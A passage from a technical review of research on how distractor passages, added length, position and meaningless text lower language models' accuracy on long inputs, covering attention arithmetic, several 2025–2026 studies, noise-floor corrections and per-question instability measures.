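| 0 | 8,103 / (8,103 + 272) | 0.97 |
| 10 | 8,103 / (8,103 + 29,810 + 245) | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8,103 / (8,103 + 298,096) | 0.03 |

The first ten hard distractors reduce the attention by 0.76, and the next ninety can reduce it by only another 0.19. This is because the denominator grows linearly with p, so its reciprocal falls steeply at first and then flattens.

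In this formula, the number of hard distractors matters much more than their share. If ten of 1,000 distractors are hard, the share is 1% instead of 10%, but attention on the gold passage is 0.20, almost the same as before. Accuracies measured at only one length cannot separate the effects of number and share, because the two rise together.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the number of misleading passages matters. Every input had 50 distractors. One decoy that closely resembled the needle cut accuracy by about a third, two cut it by about two thirds, and more decoys had little further effect. Distractors in the same format but with a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy. A model choosing at random among the needle and two decoys would also be right a third of the time, so confusion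 between lookalikes can produce the same steep initial drop.

The derivation assumes that all tokens of one kind have the same score and that the scores do not change with the mixture. It also leaves out the question and instruction tokens, which the paper's version covers with an extra term. The published formula counts every distractor token but mistakenly does not divide by the length of the gold passage, so it understates the attention on that passage. The curve still falls steeply at first.

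With the division restored, a longer gold passage should attract more attention. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) found results consistent with this in *Lost in the Haystack*, where they kept the distractors fixed and varied the amount of relevant text. On biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48% with only the answer sentence, 62% with the database query added, and 73% with the returned rows added as well. Without distractors, it scored 96% with either the shortest or the longest version. The longest version also repeats the answer, so length may not be the only thing that helped.

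### The check on real attention heads

A model computes attention in many parallel units called heads. Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in the 1–2% of heads that attend most to the gold passage, using 50 questions to pick the heads and another 150 to measure the scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gold passage scored 2 to 3 above the hard distractors and 7 to 10 above the easy filler. Hard distractors scored 5.83 above easy filler on average, which gives a hard token about 340 times the weight of an easy one.

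The gap shrank from 8.0 with 1% hard distractors to 4.1 with 90%. This violates the derivation's assumption that the gap is constant, but it makes the early loss even steeper. A more serious limitation is that the comparison used the repeated sentences about grass and sky, which are extremely easy to ignore. Gao and colleagues do not report the gap for random Wikipedia passages, and both models they measured were Llama models.

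Attention on the gold passage also differs from accuracy. When all the distractors are hard, the gold passage gets 3% of the attention in the worked example, yet Llama 3.1 8B still answered 62% of the questions correctly. Gao and colleagues also tried dividing all the scores by 0.9, which sharpens attention and should favour the gold passage, but accuracy fell at every mixture. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it. That is plausible, but it means the link between attention and answers has not been tested directly.

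### Removing passages again

If hard distractors cause the harm, filtering them out should help, but filtering also shortens the input. To separate the two effects, Gao and colleagues ran two series that shrank at the same pace, from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. The "Filter Hard" series started with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and they removed only hard distractors. The "Filter Random" series started with the proportions reversed, and they removed only random passages.

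Accuracy rose almost equally in Filter Hard and Filter Random as the input was shortened to 47,000 tokens. Filter Hard was clearly ahead only at 27,000 tokens, when 3% of its distractors were hard, compared with 97% in Filter Random. Gao and colleagues also shortened the input while holding the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three curves largely overlapped. They conclude that filters help mainly by shortening the input, unless the filters remove nearly every hard distractor.

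That conclusion holds for heavily contaminated inputs. Until the last step, the share of hard passages in both series was at least 20%, well past the steep part of the curve, so the results provide little evidence about a filter that removes five misleading passages out of ten.

The result also fits poorly with the attention formula. By 47,000 tokens, Filter Hard had lost about four fifths of its hard distractors, which should have raised attention on the gold passage roughly fivefold. Filter Random still had all of its hard distractors and should have gained little. Unless random passages draw much more attention than the repeated filler does, length must do harm in some way the formula doesn't capture.

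The accuracies on Natural Questions show how length and content combine:

| Model | Filler | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Easy | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| | Random | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| | Hard | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Easy | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| | Random | 94.0% | 91.5% |
| | Hard | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Llama lost 2 points with easy filler and 20.5 with hard distractors over the same increase in length. A longer input full of hard distractors also contains more of them, so length alone does not explain the 20.5-point drop.

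### Length with nothing to distract

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove distraction altogether. They put the evidence first and the question last, with filler in between. The tasks were GSM8K problems, multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval) and sums of three variables from a list of fifty. The filler was essays, then blank spaces, then masked text, which the model could not attend to. In another version, the spaces came before the evidence, so the evidence and question stayed together.

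Llama 3.1 8B lost this many percentage points with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Adding variables | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces in between | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Masked text in between | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |
| Spaces before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |

Masked tokens receive no attention, so they cannot draw it away from the evidence, and the formula above would predict no loss. Only the distance between the evidence and the question has changed. When the spaces come first, that distance stays short, but the model still has to process 30,000 nearly empty tokens. The longer distance and the extra tokens each hurt this model, so "length alone" covers two different effects.

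Du and colleagues asked the model to recite the evidence, to rule out a failure to find it. On MMLU, Llama reproduced the evidence and question exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, as often as with the short input. The recitations came from separate runs with a different prompt, so they show that the model could find the evidence, but not that it did so each time it answered wrongly.

Blank space harmed the performance of larger models of the time much less. GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points at 30,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The exception is a Claude model whose MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often broke the prompt's requirement to reply with only an option number. Two of Claude's four rows in the results are also identical, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues ran every experiment once.

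Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) found in *More Documents, Same Length* that models had more trouble as the number of documents grew, even when the text's length and the position of the evidence stayed constant.

### Length with ordinary text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly. Its researchers placed needles at eleven positions in essays and scientific papers of eight lengths. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and fell faster when the needle's wording was less like the question's.

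Chroma's researchers then added distractors by hand. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave a college professor's advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The effects were larger in longer inputs. Chroma published most of these results only as charts, so the effect sizes are hard to compare with those from other experiments.

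In a separate test, models answered 306 questions about past conversations, both with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. The comparison is realistic but doesn't test length alone, because the full history also contains distractors and the model has to find the evidence in it. Part of the gap for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came from the models declining to answer. In one case, Sonnet replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

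How much length hurts also seems to depend on the question. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, compared SQuAD, where one passage holds the answer, with HotpotQA, which requires facts from several. They kept up to 256 tokens around the answer and put unrelated chunks from the same dataset in front. With 200 questions from each set, the share of exact matches was:

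| Model | Questions | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | HotpotQA | 50.5% | 32.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SQuAD | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 52.0% |

According to the abstract, the loss on HotpotQA is nearly twice the loss on SQuAD. For GPT-4.1, it is about four times as large, at 27.0 points compared with 6.5.

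The design probably exaggerates the contrast. A window of 256 tokens around the answer can easily leave out the second fact that a HotpotQA question needs. The model then has to guess from partial evidence, and such guesses change easily. The loss of 27 points within 2,048 tokens is hard to attribute to length, because Gao's Llama, a much smaller model, lost 2 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens of easy filler.

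The input length at which models fail depends heavily on what the input contains. In *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026), the distractors look much like the evidence but provably do not interfere with it. The texts are up to 2,048 sentences long, or about 25,000 tokens, but models already had serious trouble picking out the evidence at 128 sentences.

### Position

The position of the evidence seems to matter most when the input also contains distracting text. Chroma found no notable effect of the needle's position in its basic test, which had no distractors, but Bianchi and colleagues found a very large one when the gold passage was among documents on related topics. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the short gold passage came first and 33% when it came near the end. With the longest version of the passage, its score fell from 84% to 65%.

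In May 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, published a test that controls position, filler and length together. They call it Context Rot Evaluation, though it is separate from Chroma's work. It moves an entire math problem, question included, from the end of the input to the middle. The filler is other math problems with solutions, the same kind of problems without solutions, or neutral prose. Nine models answered 50 GSM8K problems per condition, at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. These are some of the accuracies at the greatest length, with the problem at the end and then in the middle:

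| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | not reported |

Length alone did little harm. With the problem at the end and solved problems as filler, all nine models scored between 86% and 100% at every length. Most models also lost little when the problem was moved to the middle of neutral prose. Scores collapsed when the problem was placed among similar ones. Moving it to the middle of solved problems lowered MiMo-v2-Flash's score by 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. With unsolved problems, the losses showed no steady trend, at 76, 20 and 94 points for the same lengths.

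Many of these errors may come from answering the wrong question rather than from faulty reasoning. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When Qwen failed on a target placed among solved problems at 8,000 tokens, its answer always matched that of the last filler problem. A person who read dozens of unsolved problems might also answer the last one if the target weren't clearly labeled. Unsolved problems are therefore a doubtful kind of noise, since they can obscure which question is meant to be answered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe the effect better than position does.

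Putting a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at 8,000 tokens. However, the samples are small enough that one question is worth 2 points, and changing the random seed moved DeepSeek-V3.2's score among unsolved problems from 76% to 90%.

### What pairing the answers would add

Gao, Du, Dhara and Zhang, with their colleagues, and Chroma all report accuracy for each condition but not how individual answers changed. This matters most for the plateau in Gao's experiment. As the share of hard distractors rose from 0% to 10%, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.5%. If both conditions used the same questions, between 14.5% and 40.5% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect. From 10% to 100%, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 62.0%, and the possible range is 10.5% to 65.5%. More answers could therefore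 have switched on the plateau than during the steeper initial drop.

Paired results would also show whether length and hard distractors cause errors on the same questions. If the questions a model starts getting wrong with 128,000 tokens of easy filler are mostly those it starts getting wrong with 4,000 tokens of hard distractors, both kinds of noise are probably exposing answers that were already fragile. If the questions differ, length and hard distractors are separate problems to fix.

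Gao's data may include a rerun baseline. The paper reports accuracy at 100% hard distractors for both the easy-filler and random-filler series. No filler is left at that point, so the inputs should be the same. Across four models, four datasets and six lengths, the two accuracies never differ by more than 2.5 points, which suggests that the questions were the same and the inputs nearly so. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would show how many change when the input is almost the same.

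## Meaningless text placed before exam questions (2026)

In most tests of long inputs, researchers published only average scores, which put only loose limits on how many answers could have changed. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, from July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured the changes question by question. They put pages of made-up words before benchmark questions, collected 40 answers to each question from each model, and estimated how much of the apparent change was due to chance. Average accuracy mostly held steady, unlike in NoisyBench, where it dropped sharply. For every model, though, a small share of questions became much harder or much easier.

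### The experiment

The noise comes from a vocabulary of 10,000 pseudo-words made of random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa". The researchers filtered out real English words and built ten strings of 10,000 tokens each. One string at a time goes before the question. The questions come from four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: 500 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with up to ten options.
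- GPQA-Diamond: 190 graduate-level science questions with four options.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE): 500 very hard questions written by experts.
- SimpleQA Verified: 500 short factual questions without options.

Each of eight models answered every question 20 times on the clean input and 20 times with noise, twice for each of the ten strings. This gave 67,600 answers per model. A model grader extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the reference.

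Some of the instability in this experiment probably depends on the prompt's format, which asked for an answer with a brief explanation. A model that doesn't reason first tends to state its answer before working it out. For example, when asked for 22 / 2 + 9 on the clean input, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off first answered 19, then reached 20 in its explanation and switched to the correct option. With pseudo-words before the question, it again answered 19 first, but then wrote "11 + 9 = 19" and kept that answer.

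### Instability and Worst-tail Degradation

For each question, the basic quantity is the change in the model's success rate:

Δ = share right on noisy inputs − share right on clean inputs

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang summarize these changes with two scores. Both subtract the noise floor, the value that chance alone would give.

Instability = average of |Δ| over all questions − noise floor

Worst-tail Degradation = average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops − noise floor

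Suppose a test has ten questions. The success rate falls by 60 points on one, rises by 40 on another and by 20 on a third, and stays the same on the other seven. The average change is zero. Before subtracting the floor, Instability is (60 + 40 + 20) / 10 = 12 points, and Worst-tail Degradation is 60 points, because the worst tenth is a single question.

Instability adds gains and losses together, while the average change subtracts one from the other, so the two figures give the size of each:

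average loss = (Instability − average change) / 2

average gain = (Instability + average change) / 2

GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change, and its Instability was 4.3 points, so its losses and gains each averaged about 2.15 points.

Like correctness consistency, these scores don't change when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. Unlike a count of flips, they use success rates over many tries. If the success rate on a question falls from 100% to 40%, a user who asks it once with the noise still has a 40% chance of getting a right answer.

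### How much change chance produces

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the model's true rate on a question is 50%, the standard deviation of the share right in 20 answers is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112, or 11.2 points

The change is the difference between two such shares, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, or 15.8 points. Its average absolute size is about 12.5 points. An experimenter who ran the clean input twice and called the second batch "noisy" would see that much apparent change on average. This average falls to about 5 points at a true rate of 95%, and to zero at 100%.

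Picking out the worst questions makes the problem larger. If a model's true accuracy were 50% on all 500 questions, with or without the added text, the 50 with the largest apparent drops would still show an average drop of about 28 points. The actual floors, meaning the drops expected from chance alone, are lower because models get many questions right, or wrong, almost every time.

To find the floor, the researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times using a bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the collected answers. They assumed that the added text has no effect, so that both batches of answers to a question have the same underlying success rate. They then subtracted each score's average in the simulations from its value on the real data.

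An appendix gives a second method that needs no simulated floor. It splits the clean answers into two halves and the noisy answers into two halves. The first halves decide which questions belong to the worst tenth, and the second halves measure how far those questions fell. A question that got into the worst tenth through bad luck has no reason to be unlucky again, so the luck drops out. The researchers then swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits. These are the results for Worst-tail Degradation on GPQA, in points:

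| Model | Raw score | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.9 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |

About two thirds of the raw figure for gpt-oss-120b is due to chance. Without a floor to correct for this, the model would look nearly as fragile as GPT-5.5, and both would look far more fragile than they are.

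On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the split-sample estimate is higher than the subtracted one for all eight models, probably because subtraction removes too much. In the simulations, the worst tenth consists entirely of unlucky questions. In the real data, many questions in the worst tenth have genuine drops and ordinary luck, so chance accounts for less of the drop. The split-sample estimate can also be too low, because half the data is sometimes not enough to identify the right questions. The published scores are therefore probably conservative.

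More answers per question would shrink the floor, but halving it would take about four times as many. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from testing on one set of questions instead of another equally good set. More answers per question reduce only prediction noise. The worst tenth of GPQA is 19 questions, and when the researchers redrew the questions at random, the 95% interval for Mistral's raw score ran from 49.1 to 79.1.

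That interval holds the ten strings fixed. It accounts for chance variation in the choice of questions but not in the choice of strings, so ten other strings could give a result outside it.

### A floor in the wrong units

A noise floor is useful only if it measures the same thing as the effect it is compared with. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that require a correctly formed tool call. They ran the original prompt ten times at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and also tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as collapsing extra spaces. Average accuracy barely differed between the changed versions, but Chen and colleagues report that the changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns.

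Most of that ratio comes from a mismatch. The rerun figure is the standard deviation of a score averaged over 150 tasks. The figure for prompt changes is the standard deviation across individual results, which is naturally about twelve times larger (√150). The published correlations and deviations allow a fairer comparison, the approximate share of results that differ between two runs:

| Model | Same prompt twice | Two versions of the prompt |
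|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Harmless edits changed which tasks two of the models passed. For Llama 3.3 70B, a typical edit changed no more results than rerunning the same prompt.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang avoid this mistake, because they compute the floor with the same formula as the score.

### What the eight models scored

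These are the two scores in points, with the floor subtracted. Rounding can shift a figure by 0.1.

| Model | Instability, MMLU-Pro | Instability, GPQA | Worst tail, MMLU-Pro | Worst tail, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.8 | 3.0 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20, no reasoning | 5.4 | 6.6 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
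| Mistral Large 3 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.7 | 1.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.9 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 21.6 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its success rate on the worst tenth of GPQA questions fell by about 12 points. Mistral Large 3's success rate fell by about half on the worst tenth of both benchmarks in the table, so if it had answered one of those questions reliably before, it would then get it right only about half the time.

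Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the highest Instability on GPQA for a different reason. Most of its changes were improvements, and the worst tenth of questions contributed only 3.4 of its 16.4 points of raw Instability. A model can therefore have a high Instability score even if the noise mostly helped it, which is why the second score is needed.

Low accuracy limits how high the degradation scores on HLE can go, as it does for the no-degradation rate with retrieved documents. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of HLE correctly on clean inputs, so even if the noise had ruined every right answer, the average loss would have been 3.8 points. Its Worst-tail Degradation was lower on HLE (5.4) than on MMLU-Pro (19.7), but its average loss was larger on HLE relative to its clean accuracy. It lost about 0.6 of 3.8 points on HLE, or 16%, compared with 2.15 of 78.0 points on MMLU-Pro, or 3%. The HLE percentage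 is based on few right answers, but it suggests that a small degradation score on a hard test may not mean the model is stable.

Gains and losses also nearly cancel in a task with pictures. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that find the right place to click on a screen. Changing the visual style of the page flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%). Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, because 378 predictions went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right.

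### What averaging over ten strings hides

The researchers average over all ten strings before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects on the same question cancel. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time on the clean input, always with five of the strings, and never with the other five. Its average success rate with the strings is also 50%, so Δ is zero and the question counts as perfectly stable, even though the string completely determines whether the answer is right.

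Instability therefore measures the effect the ten strings have in common. This is a sensible way to test whether pseudo-words in general make a question harder, but it can understate the risk from one particular string.

Two answers per string are too few to estimate each string's effect on each question, but pooling them across strings and questions could show whether such effects are common. In the example, two answers always agree if they follow the same string, but agree only 44% of the time if they follow different strings. With 500 questions and ten strings, there are 5,000 same-string pairs per model. If these pairs agree no more often than different-string pairs, few such effects are cancelling each other out. This check would need no new answers from the models.

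### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang correlated the per-question changes for each pair of models and found correlations close to 0, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same pattern.

Noisy measurements also pull correlations toward zero, so the researchers split each model's answers in half and measured how well the changes in the two halves correlated. On MMLU-Pro, these correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.87. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still appear as at least 0.22, so measurement noise does not explain the absence of a shared pattern on MMLU-Pro.

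The case is weaker on the other benchmarks. The researchers describe reliability there as comparable, but on GPQA the split-half correlation was only 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two models would appear as about 0.13, which is hard to tell from zero with 190 questions.

A list of fragile questions found with one model is therefore of little use for testing another. The finding also counts against the idea that these questions are just badly written, since a badly written question should be fragile for several models.

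A model's uncertainty on a question partly predicts how much its success rate will change when meaningless text is added, but not whether it will rise or fall. The researchers compared the size of each change with s × (1 − s), where s is the success rate without the added text. This product is largest when the model is right half the time. They calculated the two quantities from separate answers so that the same random variation could not affect both. The correlation was 0.21, about half the highest value that the noise in the data would allow.

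In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly named Liverpool as second in a Champions League group on the clean input, but named Napoli when the pseudo-words were added. In another case, the noise helped. The question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw with $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead. The model answered $23 on the clean input and $13 with the noise. The reference answer is $13, which leaves out the overhead. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) looks for the cause of these changes inside the model.

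### Other kinds of text, and shorter text

Pseudo-words are rare in practice, so the researchers also tried random real tokens, web pages, and a chat history of 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark with their answers. All three produced both kinds of instability on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The chat history gave the highest Instability on both benchmarks, while pseudo-words gave the highest Worst-tail Degradation on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA. The chat history had a fixed number of exchanges instead of a fixed 10,000 tokens, so its length may explain part of the difference.

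The questions affected by different kinds of text partly overlapped, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. The average was 0.70 in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers could read that model's probability of choosing the right option directly, without sampling, so random variation did not lower the correlation. At least for that model, the presence of extra text seems to matter more than the kind of text.

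Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause some instability, with both scores clearly above the floor. Worst-tail Degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but leveled off after 100 for GPT-5.5.

The affected questions changed as the strings grew:

| Lengths compared | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 tokens | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 10 and 10,000 tokens | 0.08 | 0.24 |

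The low correlations in the second row suggest that long and short strings often affect different questions. If so, a test at one length would miss many of the questions that are fragile at another.

The first row is harder to interpret. If a tester compares results at two lengths against the same 20 clean answers, chance variation in those answers affects both measured changes. This produces a correlation of about 0.5 even if neither string has an effect. Using separate clean answers for each length avoids the problem. Sharing answers raises correlations, so it can't explain the low values in the second row.

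### More reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers removed much, but not all, of the instability. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both scores and brought them close to GPT-5.5's. Raising effort from medium to high did not further reduce Worst-tail Degradation for either model. With high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

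GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning mode, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. Its scores on the four benchmarks, in points:

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Instability | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 → 81.2 | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
| GPQA | 57.3 → 64.1 | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 |
| HLE | 3.8 → 4.6 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 30.4 → 32.2 | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

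On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by 3.2 points while Instability fell by more than two thirds, so accuracy alone would badly understate the improvement. The benefit was smaller on SimpleQA, where the model either recalls a fact or doesn't, and has less to check by working through steps.

The added text can also cut the reasoning short. With high effort on MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 2,041 reasoning tokens on clean inputs and 1,631 with pseudo-words, though its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found a much stronger effect with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before the problem. The models recognized the plays as irrelevant, but they reasoned less. These are some of the results on GPQA-Diamond:

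| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% → 57.6% | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% → 82.1% | 12,364 → 6,939 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% → 89.6% | 12,927 → 10,922 |

The steady averages in *The Illusion of Robustness* thus do not hold for every length, kind of text and reasoning setting. The loss of 20.7 points for gpt-oss-120b is visible in the average itself.

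Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the added text itself caused the shortening. They took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model rewrite them with and without the added text. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time without the added text and 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in front. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the added text. Since the reasoning up to that point was the same, the added text made the model quicker to stop checking.

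But less checking does not explain the whole loss. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model on inputs with irrelevant text until its reasoning on them was almost as long as on clean inputs. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the model still lost 6.3 points on a set of math problems, compared with 5.4 before the training.

### Instability during training

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also tested the open model OLMo-3 7B at different stages of training, using intermediate versions released by its developers. They used 500 questions from MMLU, an older four-option test, with 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words, and measured the probability the model gave to the right option. These scores need no floor because this method has no sampling noise.

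The model gradually became sensitive to the added text during pretraining, as it learned from large amounts of text and its scores improved. In midtraining, a later stage with a different mixture of data, this sensitivity rose sharply, then settled at a lower level while performance kept improving. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, changed scores on the unaltered questions only modestly but made answers much less stable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two responses, improved performance and made answers even less stable.

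Two other model families show the same increase between the base model and the version prepared for users:

| Model | Clean score | Average change | Instability | Worst tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, finished | 73.8 | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5 | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, finished | 78.5 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |

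The finished Gemma model looks more robust than its base version on average, with a change of −0.1 instead of −0.5, but its drop on the worst tenth of questions is much larger.

Part of the increase may arise because finished models are more confident than base models. If a base model's probability for the right option falls from 55% to 40%, its preferred answer may change, but the measured drop is only 15 points. A finished model that makes the same switch might go from 95% to 5%, a drop of 90 points. Counting how often the preferred option changes would show whether finished models also switch answers more often. A better model also has more right answers to lose, although that hardly applies to Qwen, whose clean score barely rose.

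Worst-tail Degradation also reflects changes unrelated to knowledge. One early OLMo checkpoint scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give, yet its Worst-tail Degradation was 17.7 points, presumably because the pseudo-words shifted its preference among the letters A to D.

Worst-tail Degradation also varied with the training data. From that checkpoint, further training on question-answer text raised it to 20.0, while training on math and code lowered it to 16.1. Both improved the clean score by similar amounts. The final mixture had the best clean score, 47.4%, and the highest Worst-tail Degradation, 22.1. Each mixture had only one training run, so differences this small could come from variation between runs rather than from the data.

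Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, also point to supervised fine-tuning. They tested whether models use a relevant passage, and found that this stage made Llama and OLMo models favor passages that are short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO removed these preferences in a small Llama model but strengthened the preference for similar wording in a larger one. They attribute this difference to the response pairs in the training data. The rise in instability after DPO in OLMo-3 may likewise come from the particular data used rather than from DPO itself.

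### Questions that need nothing from the input

In all these tests, the added text comes before the complete question, so the model can ignore everything before the question without missing anything it needs to answer. When a question is about documents, the model has to find and use the relevant passage while ignoring most of the input.

In an example from Du and colleagues, a model fails that second task. The input states that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1. The question follows after 25,000 blank spaces: if x3 = x2 + 46, what is x3? The model repeats both facts, writes that x2 also equals 100, and then replies that it can't find x3 because it doesn't know the value of x2. Without the spaces, it answers 146.

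The instability that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured could therefore be larger in document question answering, where more can go wrong. It could also be smaller, because a passage that states the answer may make a model more consistent than if it relied on unreliable recall. Applying their method to documents would settle the question, with repeated answers collected on clean and noisy inputs that both contain the gold passage.

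## Comparing a model's answers with each other, without an answer key (2024 and 2026)

The Instability score in the pseudo-word experiment required an answer key and did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Comparing a model's answers with each other detects those changes and needs no key, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. Researchers have used such comparisons to check whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers, and to guess which answers are right when no key is available.

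### Known and unknown questions

The 2024 survey by Shaier and colleagues includes an experiment with 15 question-answering systems and five datasets. Most of the systems are small models from 2018 to 2020, such as BERT, so the scores are out of date.

The researchers first asked each system every question without a passage. They classed the questions it answered correctly as known to that system and the rest as unknown. They then asked each question five more times, each time with a random passage from a different question, and counted how often the answer stayed the same as without a passage. They treated an unchanged answer as ideal even when it repeated a mistake on an unknown question, because an unrelated passage gives no reason to answer differently.

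This is answer consistency, measured separately for answers that started right and those that started wrong. The six multiple-choice systems pick the highest-scoring option without random sampling, so a rerun should give the same answers, and the changes must come from the passage.

In a separate test, the researchers kept the correct passage and added a string of words as a distractor. A program chose the words that most reduced the system's probability of picking the right option, so this is close to a worst case. Here are the results for SciQ (science questions) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions), with known questions before the slash and unknown ones after it:

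| System | SciQ: points lost to distractor | SciQ: same answer with irrelevant passage | MedMCQA: points lost to distractor | MedMCQA: same answer with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.9 / 48.9 | 82.8% / 73.8% | 8.4 / 17.3 | 66.7% / 61.6% |
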